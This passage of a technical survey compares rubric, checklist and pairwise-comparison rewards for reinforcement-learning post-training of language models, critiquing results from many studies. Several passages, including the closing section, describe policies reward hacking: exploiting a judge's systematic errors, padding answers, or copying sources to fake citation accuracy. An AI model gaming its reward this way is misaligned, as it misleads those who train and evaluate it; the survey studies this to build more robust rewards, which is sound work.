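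Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced many of the human comparisons with comparisons by a model following a fixed list of written principles. This made the standards explicit, but the same list had to cover every request. For example, a judge can't determine from a principle about avoiding harm alone that 780 mEq of bicarbonate is too much.

Training on verifiable rewards for mathematics and code produced the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, but it left out advice, writing and most other everyday requests.

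OpenAI brought more specific standards into safety training in 2024. Its rule-based rewards used a model to answer yes-or-no questions about a reply, such as whether a refusal was judgmental. In December, it introduced deliberative alignment, which taught reasoning models the text of its safety policies and rewarded their answers with a judge that could read those policies. The standards now depended on the type of request, but still not on the individual prompt.

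Prompt-specific criteria spread in the summer of 2025. Within two months, research teams published work that used them to choose training pairs, to reward answers directly and to build a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July, judged its own answers to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs against several sets of rubrics. Moonshot continued to train this judge on tasks with checkable answers to keep its standards reliable.

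### Training on medical rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini scored sixteen answers to each prompt. In their most informative experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric in its prompt. For the rubric runs, a model wrote the criteria with or without seeing a reference answer. These are the trained models' HealthBench scores, in percent:

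| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Score guided by a rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

Rubrics added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. A reference alone added 7.8 points to the overall score. Part of a rubric's benefit therefore comes from information that a reference could supply just as well. Training on the physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, while training the model to imitate expert answers, without a judge, gave 20.4%.

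Gunjal and colleagues' weakest prompt-specific rubrics beat the reference-guided score by only 0.3 points (32.0 against 31.7), which is too small a gap to support their claim that the rubrics significantly outperform it. In a separate experiment on the parts of a rubric, they again used rubrics that o3-mini had written from reference answers, and the model reached 37.2% instead of 35.9%. If the two set-ups were otherwise the same, repeating a run can shift the score by more than a point. On that basis, the human-written and model-written rubrics also tie, while the gains of 4 and 8 points are probably real.

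The same experiment tested the importance labels (Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall). Without labels, the model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric, so the labels don't seem to help. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, which suggests that the extra criteria do help, although leaving out the Pitfall criteria made no difference. A judge that reads the whole rubric can probably tell without a label that a safe dose matters more than a remark about severity. The finding about labels doesn't carry over to a weighted sum, where the weights directly affect the score.

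HealthBench also grades answers against lists of criteria, so a model trained on rubrics gets practice for this kind of test. One result suggests that this matters. When Qwen-7B wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 31.9%, close to the 32.4% it reached with o3-mini's rubrics and well above the 23.9% from training on overall scores. Such a small model adds little medical knowledge, so its rubrics may help mainly because they reward answers that cover many separate points, as HealthBench does.

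In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on the benchmark, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would also get inflated benchmark scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often such judges wrongly mark a criterion as met.

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, avoids both problems because it is multiple-choice. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with science rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 7% over training with an overall score. For a model that gets about a third of the questions right, that is a little over 2 percentage points, or four or five questions. They averaged ten test runs with the answer options in different orders, so option order is unlikely to explain the gain. But averaging test runs doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the model again.

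**The choice of judge.** The benefit of a rubric also depended on which model judged the answers in training. On another set of medical training runs, the results were:

| Judge during training | Overall score (%) | With a rubric (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 25.4 | 26.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 24.9 | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 22.0 | 26.7 | 4.7 |

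The weakest judge gained the most, which fits the earlier finding that rubrics improve small judges' accuracy most. With the two middle judges, the gain is within the likely variation between runs. Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics make results depend less on the judge, but the gap between the best and worst judges barely narrows, from 3.4 points without rubrics to 2.9 with them.

### Checklists for choosing training pairs

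The cleanest comparison of rubrics with overall scores is in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The same judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the whole answer in one case and each item on a checklist in the other. Both cases used nearly the same prompt and averaged 25 scores from 0 to 100.

To write the checklists, they had four small models answer each of 130,000 user instructions. Qwen2.5-72B then read these answers, listed the ways an answer to that instruction could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

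They used the checklist scores to build preference pairs, not as rewards in GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each instruction, and they labeled the one with the higher weighted score as better. They kept the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one checklist item. They then trained the model on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model.

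The table compares this with training on the same judge's overall scores and with training on scores from Skywork, a leading reward model of the time. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers follow detailed instructions, and the other two benchmarks test general requests.

| Source of the training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
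| Overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Training on overall scores made the model slightly worse on most of these tests, while training on checklists improved it on all four. The average IFEval score followed the same pattern, at 77.3 before training, 75.2 after training on overall scores and 78.6 after training on checklists. The programs account for only some of the difference, since the model still reached 73.8 on FollowBench when only the judge checked the items.

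One example shows why the overall score failed. A user asked for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. One answer was a correct translation, and the other was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave both an overall score of 100, so training on that score could not favor the correct answer. When the judge had to check whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct answer 95.2 and the jumble 0.

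The paper's title overstates its results. The Skywork reward model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard, but it lowered the FollowBench score. Length explains part of its lead on AlpacaEval, where the length-corrected scores are 41.5 for Skywork and 37.1 for checklists. Checklists are better at teaching a model to meet stated requirements, while a good reward model may be better at teaching it what people like in an ordinary chat.

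The checklist method trained the better instruction-follower, even though it was a less accurate judge than Skywork. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, it chose the better answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork. The gap was wider on safety, at 71.4% against 93.0%. These results are a reason not to choose a reward by its benchmark accuracy alone.

The method for writing the checklist also matters. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the items from the instruction alone, without seeing any failed answers, the model trained with them scored 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3. Its IFEval average was 76.9, slightly below the starting model's. Such checklists may mostly repeat the instruction, so a model that already follows instructions has little to learn from them.

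### Seven benchmarks and one large gain

Most of these results come from a narrow range of tasks. Li and colleagues built the ARES dataset from web documents. It contains about 102,000 questions across ten subject areas, with an average of 11 weighted criteria each. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on this data with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and tested it on seven benchmarks.

They kept the questions and the GRPO set-up the same and changed only the reward. The judge gave an overall score, applied a fixed list of general criteria, compared the answer with the reference, or applied the question's own rubric. The fourth column of the table averages two tests of code, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge:

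| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Knowledge, math and code | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 57.3 | 49.5 |
| General rubric | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 57.9 | 51.8 |
| Reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 56.5 | 46.3 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 58.6 | 52.7 |

The question-specific rubric has the highest average, 3.2 points above that of the overall score. But nearly all of that lead comes from IFEval, where it scores about 21 points higher. Without IFEval, the general rubric is slightly ahead, and the four averages, in the order of the table, are 52.1, 52.8, 52.2 and 52.3.

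On HealthBench and WritingBench, training with the question-specific rubric gave worse results than training with the overall score. Both benchmarks are close to non-verifiable tasks, unlike IFEval, whose instructions can be checked. This experiment therefore supports question-specific rubrics for teaching models to follow precise instructions, but not for teaching them to give medical advice or write.

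The reference-answer reward did best on HealthBench but very badly on IFEval. A judge that rewards similarity to a good medical answer will favor the right facts and warnings. But when an instruction sets strict formatting rules, an answer can match the reference's content and still break all of them.

ARES and Gunjal and colleagues disagree most on HealthBench, possibly because their training questions differed. Gunjal and colleagues trained on prompts like HealthBench's, so their criteria described what a patient or doctor in such a conversation needs. ARES's criteria describe what a particular web document contains, and only about one question in seven is about medicine. A judge that gives an overall score or uses a general rubric rewards broad qualities such as completeness and clarity, which may transfer better to a new kind of conversation. The judges also differed, and a rubric helps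 a stronger judge less.

On open-ended medical questions, training with a judge worked better than imitation, whatever the judging format. When Li and colleagues trained the model to copy ARES's reference answers, it scored 35.8 on HealthBench, below all four versions trained with a judge. Gunjal and colleagues also found that imitation did worse than training with a judge, even when the judge gave only a plain overall score.

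### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will produce. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric rewards the safe dose, and the policy learns to give it but also learns to add a paragraph of irrelevant chemistry. No criterion penalizes the paragraph, so the reward doesn't fall. The rubric also wouldn't reward a useful new habit, such as recommending a repeat blood test.

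Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no finite, fixed set of criteria can capture every possible true standard of quality. They use the proof to argue that rubrics are better than single scores, but it also applies to fixed rubrics, so it more naturally supports letting the criteria change.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria to the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, they take eight answers from the current policy and eight from an earlier version, and pair them up. The model o3-mini lists the differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't already cover and turns the meaningful ones into weighted criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. The judge then grades the answers on both the old and new criteria.

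They also derive a limit on how much missing criteria can distort training. Let g_U be the update the policy would receive if the rubric contained every criterion that matters, and g_R the update it actually receives. Then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ S × (sum of the sizes of the missing weights)

Here S measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 4, adding one with a weight of 1 lowers the upper limit on the error by a quarter, though the actual error may not fall by as much. This calculation assumes that the new criterion belongs on the ideal list and has the right weight, but o3-mini may get either wrong.

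For the experiments, people wrote rubrics for about 1,500 general prompts and 1,900 scientific ones. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on each set separately. These are the results for the general prompts. The held-out score comes from human-written rubrics for new prompts, and the other columns are win rates:

| Reward | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
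|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Overall score | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Fixed rubrics by a model | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Fixed rubrics by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics plus new criteria | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

As training rewards, fixed rubrics written by a model did no better on the whole than an overall score. These rubrics were written without reference answers. Also, o3-mini gave the overall scores while the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria, so the overall scores may have come from a stronger judge. Human-written rubrics did better than both, and adding criteria during training gave the best results.

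Correcting for answer length removes most of the gains on AlpacaEval. Fixed human rubrics raised the win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the corrected rate stayed at about 28%. The trained model apparently won mainly because it wrote longer answers. The new criteria raised the uncorrected win rate by 25 points over the starting model, but the corrected rate by only about 2.

Rubric rewards don't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* reports a small experiment in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on expert-written criteria for following complex instructions. The average rubric score on prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the answers became 33% shorter. The researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the gain may be slightly inflated. The difference in length may come from the criteria, because an answer to a precise instruction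 can fail by including too much, while a rubric for general advice mostly rewards more content.

On the scientific prompts, the results for GPQA-Diamond resemble those of Gunjal and colleagues. Accuracy was 34.5% with the overall score, 36.6% with model-written rubrics, 36.2% with human-written ones and 38.1% with new criteria added. The starting model scored 34.7%, so training with the overall score did not improve accuracy on this test. Two studies with different training data have now found a gain of about 2 points from rubrics, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either study alone.

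Comparing answers was important for finding new criteria. When o3-mini saw one answer at a time instead of a pair, the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate fell from 55.0% to 48.1%. A model may notice an irrelevant paragraph more easily when a second answer lacks it. Using comparison only to suggest criteria also avoids some of the risks of comparison, because the judge still grades each answer separately.

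**Criteria found by searching.** In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B to search the web and write long reports with citations. A judge may not know whether a claim in such a report is true, so before training, the researchers searched the web for each question and had GPT-4.1 write the initial criteria from the results.

At each training step, GPT-4.1 also read the policy's answers and the sources it had found, then wrote two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful findings that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and negative criteria penalize bad habits, such as copying a source word for word to make the citations look accurate. The method drops any new criterion on which every answer gets the same score, since such a criterion can't affect the advantages, and keeps those whose scores vary most. The criteria from the first search stay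 throughout training, because otherwise a criterion about a safe dose, for example, could disappear just when every answer fails it.

The average score on four benchmarks, including HealthBench, rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. Changing the criteria instead of using fixed search-based rubrics accounts for at most 2 points of this gain, though the gap grew as training went on. Shao and colleagues also trained the model on random rewards, which did worse than both kinds of rubric. This control matters because some Qwen models improve even with meaningless rewards.

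A shorter experiment compared fixed rewards over 500 training steps, starting from a score of 54.7. A single general grading prompt, which is close to an overall score, raised it to 54.8. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory raised it to 55.6, and rubrics based on a search raised it to 56.7. Nearly all the gains were on one benchmark about scientific literature. On HealthBench, the search-based rubrics raised the score only from 37.5 to 37.9. The final run gained much more, but it took far more training, about 27,000 GPU hours, and the researchers didn't train a model on overall scores for as long.

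They also tested whether the policy was just learning from stronger OpenAI models. In one run, Qwen3-8B, the model that training had started from, wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when OpenAI's models did both jobs. So most of the gain at that stage didn't need a stronger judge. However, the policy had already been trained on 16,000 examples written by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning began.

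### Rubric rewards in company research

Companies produced much of this work. Gunjal, Rezaei and their colleagues worked at Scale AI, which sells training data, and the checklist research began at Apple. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and used it to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples.

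The model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, with most of the improvement in writing and emotional intelligence. The largest gain was 13 points on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.9. The main results compare the trained model with its starting point and with the much larger DeepSeek-V3, so they don't show whether training on overall scores would have worked as well.

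Their practical findings are more useful for this question. Adding rubrics alone brought marginal gains, whether people or models wrote them, and using a single rubric risked the policy exploiting it. Training on strict instructions and creative tasks together often lowered overall performance, probably because the two kinds of task conflict. They therefore trained the model on instructions first and on open-ended tasks later. Before each stage, they removed prompts on which the model already scored very high or very low.

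They also moved away from a simple weighted sum. They use gates for critical criteria and give less additional credit for a quality once the answer is good enough on it. On the bicarbonate question, the reduced credit would stop a policy from continually raising its reward by explaining the formula at length.

Rubric training can carry over between subjects. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports the share of criteria that research plans fully met. On machine-learning plans, Qwen-3-30B's share rose from 23.2% to 30.2% after training on that subject, and to 25.6% after training on medical plans. The model must have learned something more general than medical facts, perhaps how to write a complete plan or what this kind of judge rewards.

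Newer methods use the rubric for more than scoring. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (October 2026) groups criteria by the ability they test, gives the policy extra help with its weakest abilities, and tries to keep progress on one ability from being lost in the average. This training raised scores on science questions by up to 7.4 points over the starting model.

A judge can use both a rubric and an overall score. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a judge based on Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 72.2% accuracy on the second version of RewardBench with rubrics alone and 76.5% when it also gave an overall score. Adding programs to test checkable requirements raised this to 78.1%. The checklist experiments showed that accuracy on a judge benchmark is a poor guide to training results. But the combination makes sense, because an overall score can penalize a fault that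 no criterion mentions, and a rubric can separate two answers that the judge would otherwise both score 100.

The direct comparisons with overall scores all used policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, usually with a larger model as the judge or rubric writer. Frontier models can benefit less from this kind of help, because few judges are more capable than they are. DR Tulu's run with Qwen3-8B in every role suggests that a larger model may not be necessary, but it is a single run with a small model.

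## Whether training should rank answers against each other or score them separately

Overall scores and rubric scores both grade one answer at a time, which is a problem in GRPO when the scores are equal. If a judge gives four answers 8, 8, 8 and 8, this gives the policy no training signal, even if one answer is clearly the best. Comparing answers makes such ties less likely, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers, so scoring them separately takes less compute.

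### Win rates as rewards

The simplest way to turn comparisons into rewards is the win rate, an answer's share of wins against the others in its group:

reward = number of wins / (number of answers in the group − 1)

In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven has a win rate of 5/7, or 0.71. Suppose four answers to the bicarbonate question win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. Their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so all four answers now affect training.

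However, the advantages would be the same whether the winner gave a much safer dose or was only slightly better worded. In a strict order, neighbors are always one win apart, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that win counts reflect the size of quality differences. If the answers are equally good, a judge that keeps picking winners turns noise into a full-strength training signal. Allowing ties helps only if the judge uses them, and the pairwise judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested almost never did.

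Win rates within a group also can't show whether the policy is improving, because they average 0.5 however good the answers are. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked progress by comparing the policy with GPT-4o.

Circular preferences can bring back the ties that comparison is meant to avoid. Suppose a judge votes five times on each pair and prefers A to C by 5–0, C to B by 4–1 and B to A by 3–2. Each answer has one win, so all three get the same reward. To break such ties, Wang and colleagues accept the preferences with the widest margins first and drop any that would complete a circle. In this example, the preference for B over A is dropped, which leaves the order A, C, B. Five votes per pair also take five times as many calls as one vote.

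### How many calls each reward takes

These are the numbers of judge calls for one prompt with eight answers:

| Reward | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| One overall score per answer | 8 |
| Every pair, in one order | 28 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 |
| 7.5 criteria per answer, one call each | about 60 |
| Every pair on four criteria, one call each | 112 |

Checking every criterion in its own call takes slightly more calls than comparing every pair in both orders. Comparison therefore takes more calls mainly when the alternative is to give each answer an overall score or to check the whole rubric in one call. The calls also differ in length, since a comparison includes two answers and a criterion check includes only one.

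Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one, with eight answers per prompt and the same hardware. They therefore ran only a small experiment with pairwise judges.

Comparing every answer with the same answer saves judge calls. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes picking one answer in the group at random and comparing the other seven with it in both orders, which takes 14 calls. But if the judge only names a winner, each of the seven can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so many will tie.

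### Evidence for comparison

Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 3.2 3B on the same human preferences. One gave each answer a number, and the other wrote out its reasoning and named the better of two answers. The second was much better at ranking answers, but most of that advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning, where the researchers used the probability of its verdict as the reward. After written reasoning, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, so large and small improvements can get nearly the same reward.

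Using win counts instead of probabilities as the reward raised the trained policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2. Both rewards came from comparisons, so the result shows that how verdicts are turned into rewards matters, but it doesn't show that comparison beats separate scoring.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, compares the two formats. It reports that when answers were scored separately, the rewards within each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Rewards based on the judge's preference probabilities were close to the maximum even when answers differed trivially. Simple verdicts comparing each answer with an anchor, a fixed answer to the same prompt, worked better than either method. The anchor also stayed in the same position for every answer in a group, so any advantage from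 being first or second applied to all of them equally and canceled out. Human raters preferred the finished model to GLM 5.2, another language model, 56.3% of the time.

**Comparing on each criterion.** *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. For each prompt, the judge compares every pair of answers on each of three to five criteria. The win rates form a matrix with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion. A criterion's weight depends on its original importance, how well it separates the current answers, and how little it repeats other criteria.

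The reward then depends on how close an answer comes to the best results in the group. The method combines the highest win rate on each criterion into an ideal profile and the lowest ones into a worst profile, after scaling and weighting them. The reward is

distance from the worst / (distance from the worst + distance from the ideal)

An answer at a distance of 0.6 from the worst profile and 0.3 from the ideal gets 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67.

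Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts with this reward and several others. The table includes a control that differs only in having the judge score each answer separately. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, was the best of their ordinary pointwise methods.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, one call per criterion | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
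| Comparison, all criteria in one call | 83.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Win counts, as in *RRC* | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| Separate scores in the same scheme | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
| DAPO with separate scores | 68.2 | 33.5 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 56.1 |

In the controlled test, training that ranked answers against each other scored about 5 points higher than training that scored them separately (63.0 against 57.9). The formula for combining the win rates also matters, since a plain weighted average gave only 59.8.

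The gain is 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4 on Arena-Hard v2, where a judge compares the model's answers with another model's, but less than 2 on each of the other two benchmarks. The same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged the answers in training and on the benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from learning to win this judge's comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the lead over DAPO was 32 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2 on WritingBench.

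The full method used 2 billion judge tokens, about 29 times as many as DAPO. Asking for all the criteria in one call per pair cut this to 0.52 billion and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points, so that version is the better trade-off.

### Tournaments instead of all pairs

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons with a knockout tournament. The judge compares the eight answers in four random pairs, using a rubric to pick each winner. It then compares the four winners in two pairs and the last two answers in a final, for a total of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls.

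Each win earns a point, so the champion has three points, the losing finalist two, the other two semifinalists one each, and the remaining four answers none. A good answer can meet the eventual champion in the first round and get no points, so the method can repeat the tournament with new pairs and add up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the highest in the group becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.

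They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to research questions on the web and write long reports, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The pointwise row averages five methods, and the times are for the first pass through the training data:

| Reward | Calls per prompt | Hours | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
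| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Tournaments reduced the number of calls more than they reduced the time taken. A single tournament used one fewer call than pointwise scoring but took five times as long, perhaps because a comparison can't start until both reports are finished and each round has to wait for the previous one.

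The best result after the second pass was 55.1, from a version in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four. The strongest baseline was GDPO, a pointwise method, at 50.7. GDPO scores each criterion separately and puts the scores on a common scale within the group before combining them. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but that figure is the lead over comparing all pairs. After enough training, GDPO did as well as comparing all pairs.

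Picking the best version also makes the tournaments look better than they are. Yang and colleagues tried ten versions, training each once, and the scores after the second pass ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. More repeats did not consistently raise the score. The ten versions averaged 51.8, only about a point above GDPO.

Better evidence comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a judge that played no part in training. It graded models from the first pass, including four versions for which the training judge had picked two winners from each group of four. These four scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for GDPO. The differences were much smaller on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, where the four tournament versions in the table scored 51.1 to 52.5, all pairs scored 51.7 and the best pointwise method scored 50.6.

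Shen and colleagues also tested this method, and it averaged 57.8, well below the 61.8 for win counts over all pairs. Their prompts were ordinary requests instead of long research tasks. Tournaments may suit long reports better, but with so few training runs, chance could also explain part of the disagreement.

### Two rewards that stopped distinguishing answers

With either format, a judge can fail to distinguish between the answers in a group. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also trained agents to search the web and write reports. In the first trial, the judge marked each criterion as not satisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). The score was close to 1 in about half of the cases, so it hardly separated good reports from poor ones.

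In the second trial, the judge compared each report with one by a stronger teacher model and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The agent's early reports were worse than the teacher's, so nearly all of them lost. When all eight reports lose, the policy learns as little as it would if all eight got perfect scores.

Their final design combines the two formats. The judge reads the agent's report next to a reference report, but gives each of them a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted totals, scaled to between 0 and 1, produce a relative score:

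relative score = agent's total / (agent's total + reference's total)

If the reference gets 0.80, a report with 0.72 has a relative score of 0.47 and one with 0.60 has 0.43. A relative score of 0.5 or more earns a reward of 1. The reward drops to 0.75 below 0.5, to 0.5 below 0.475, to 0.25 below 0.45 and to zero below 0.425. The two reports therefore earn different rewards, 0.5 and 0.25, although both score below the reference.

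The steps keep small, possibly random score differences from affecting training, but they create some new ties. Every report at least as good as the reference gets a reward of 1, so the reward would again stop separating reports if the agent overtook the reference. The first two designs failed in preliminary trials, not in a controlled comparison, so it isn't clear how much the final one improved on them. But the second failure shows that an anchor should be close to the policy's own level, or that the judge should record how far an answer falls short.

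Xie and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs of reports ranked by rubric score. Training was unstable and the reports didn't improve. They suspect that small gaps in rubric scores often didn't reflect real differences in quality, which would also be a problem for rankings in GRPO.

### The case for separate scores

Criterion verdicts contain more information than a preference. As Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a developer can derive a preference from the verdicts by comparing two answers' totals, but can't recover the verdicts from a preference.

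Comparing answers on each criterion, as *MatrixReward* does, solves only part of this problem. It can show that Answer A's dose is better than Answer B's, but not that A's dose is safe. If all eight answers recommend dangerous doses, the least dangerous one can still get a win rate of 1. GRPO also favors the best answer in a bad group when answers are scored separately, but with separate verdicts a developer can see that every answer failed the dose criterion and drop the prompt.

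Separate verdicts can also be quick and inexpensive to produce, even with a call for every criterion. Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read verdicts from the internal activity of Qwen3-1.7B instead of having a model write them. The 3,766 example verdicts from GPT-4o cost about $2.43. Training with the probe as the judge raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised the same policy's score to 0.594 and took nearly eleven times as much judging time.

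GPT-4o also graded the final answers, which favors a probe trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. But in a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the starting model on 72 of 100 questions.

A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the small one on a fixed set of answers, but it trained a worse policy, which scored 0.506. The larger probes gave more answers extreme scores, so fewer score differences remained within each group. This may explain the worse result. Xie, Lin and colleagues had the same problem with their first reward.

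**Breaking ties without comparison.** Yes-or-no verdicts easily produce ties, since an answer graded on four equally weighted criteria can get only five scores. *Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the judge is 95% sure that one answer meets the dose criterion and 70% sure that another does, the answers score 0.90 and 0.40 on that criterion instead of 1 each.

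Reducing ties helps only if the judge's confidence reflects real differences between answers. On InfoBench, a test of instruction-following, the yes-or-no verdicts tied 140 of 488 pairs. The probabilities ranked 98 of these correctly and preserved 305 of the 312 correct verdicts. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 84%, counting a tie as half right. On another test, IFBench, the probabilities ranked 68 of 115 tied pairs correctly but lost 21 correct verdicts, and accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%.

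Jiang and colleagues then used the scores as rewards in GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average across six instruction-following and chat metrics rose from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.2 when RM-R1, the reasoning judge, supplied the reward. This shows that a pointwise reward can compete with a strong pairwise judge, but it isn't a direct test of separate scoring because the judges differed in training as well as format.

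### When to use each

Separate scores are better when experts can state the requirements in advance, as with a drug dose, or when developers need to know whether an answer is acceptable at all. They are also the sensible starting point when judging costs limit training. Before switching to comparisons, a developer can sample a few hundred groups of answers and count how often the rewards tie. If ties are common, averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, may fix them without extra calls. Liu and colleagues did this with their pointwise judges, while the pointwise methods in Yang and colleagues' experiments used only the number the judge wrote.

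Comparison is worth the extra calls when ties remain after that and the tied answers differ in ways that matter, which is often true of long research reports. If each answer is compared with a suitable anchor, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of answers. Comparing all pairs makes more sense for small groups, or when no anchor is close in quality to the policy's answers.

Ranking answers against each other is riskier than scoring them separately when an answer's style can mislead the judge. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, distractors flipped far more pairwise verdicts than pointwise ones. But separate scoring isn't a reliable defense under heavy training, because Liu and colleagues' policies learned to exploit both kinds of judge.

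## What happens when a model is trained hard against its judge

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1 in 1,000 answers on a benchmark. This lowers the judge's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would hardly notice. In training, the policy may write hundreds of answers per step, and it will eventually write one of this kind. The judge rewards it, and such answers become more common. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a judge's errors only add noise when the answers are fixed, but a systematic error becomes an incentive when the policy can change its answers.

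GRPO strengthens this incentive on hard prompts, because a judge's mistake has the most influence where the policy rarely earns a reward by answering well. If a judge wrongly accepts one of eight answers and rightly rejects the other seven, the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.6. If five of the other seven are good and also earn the reward, the same bad answer gets only about +0.6.

### Why a benchmark score doesn't show that a judge is safe

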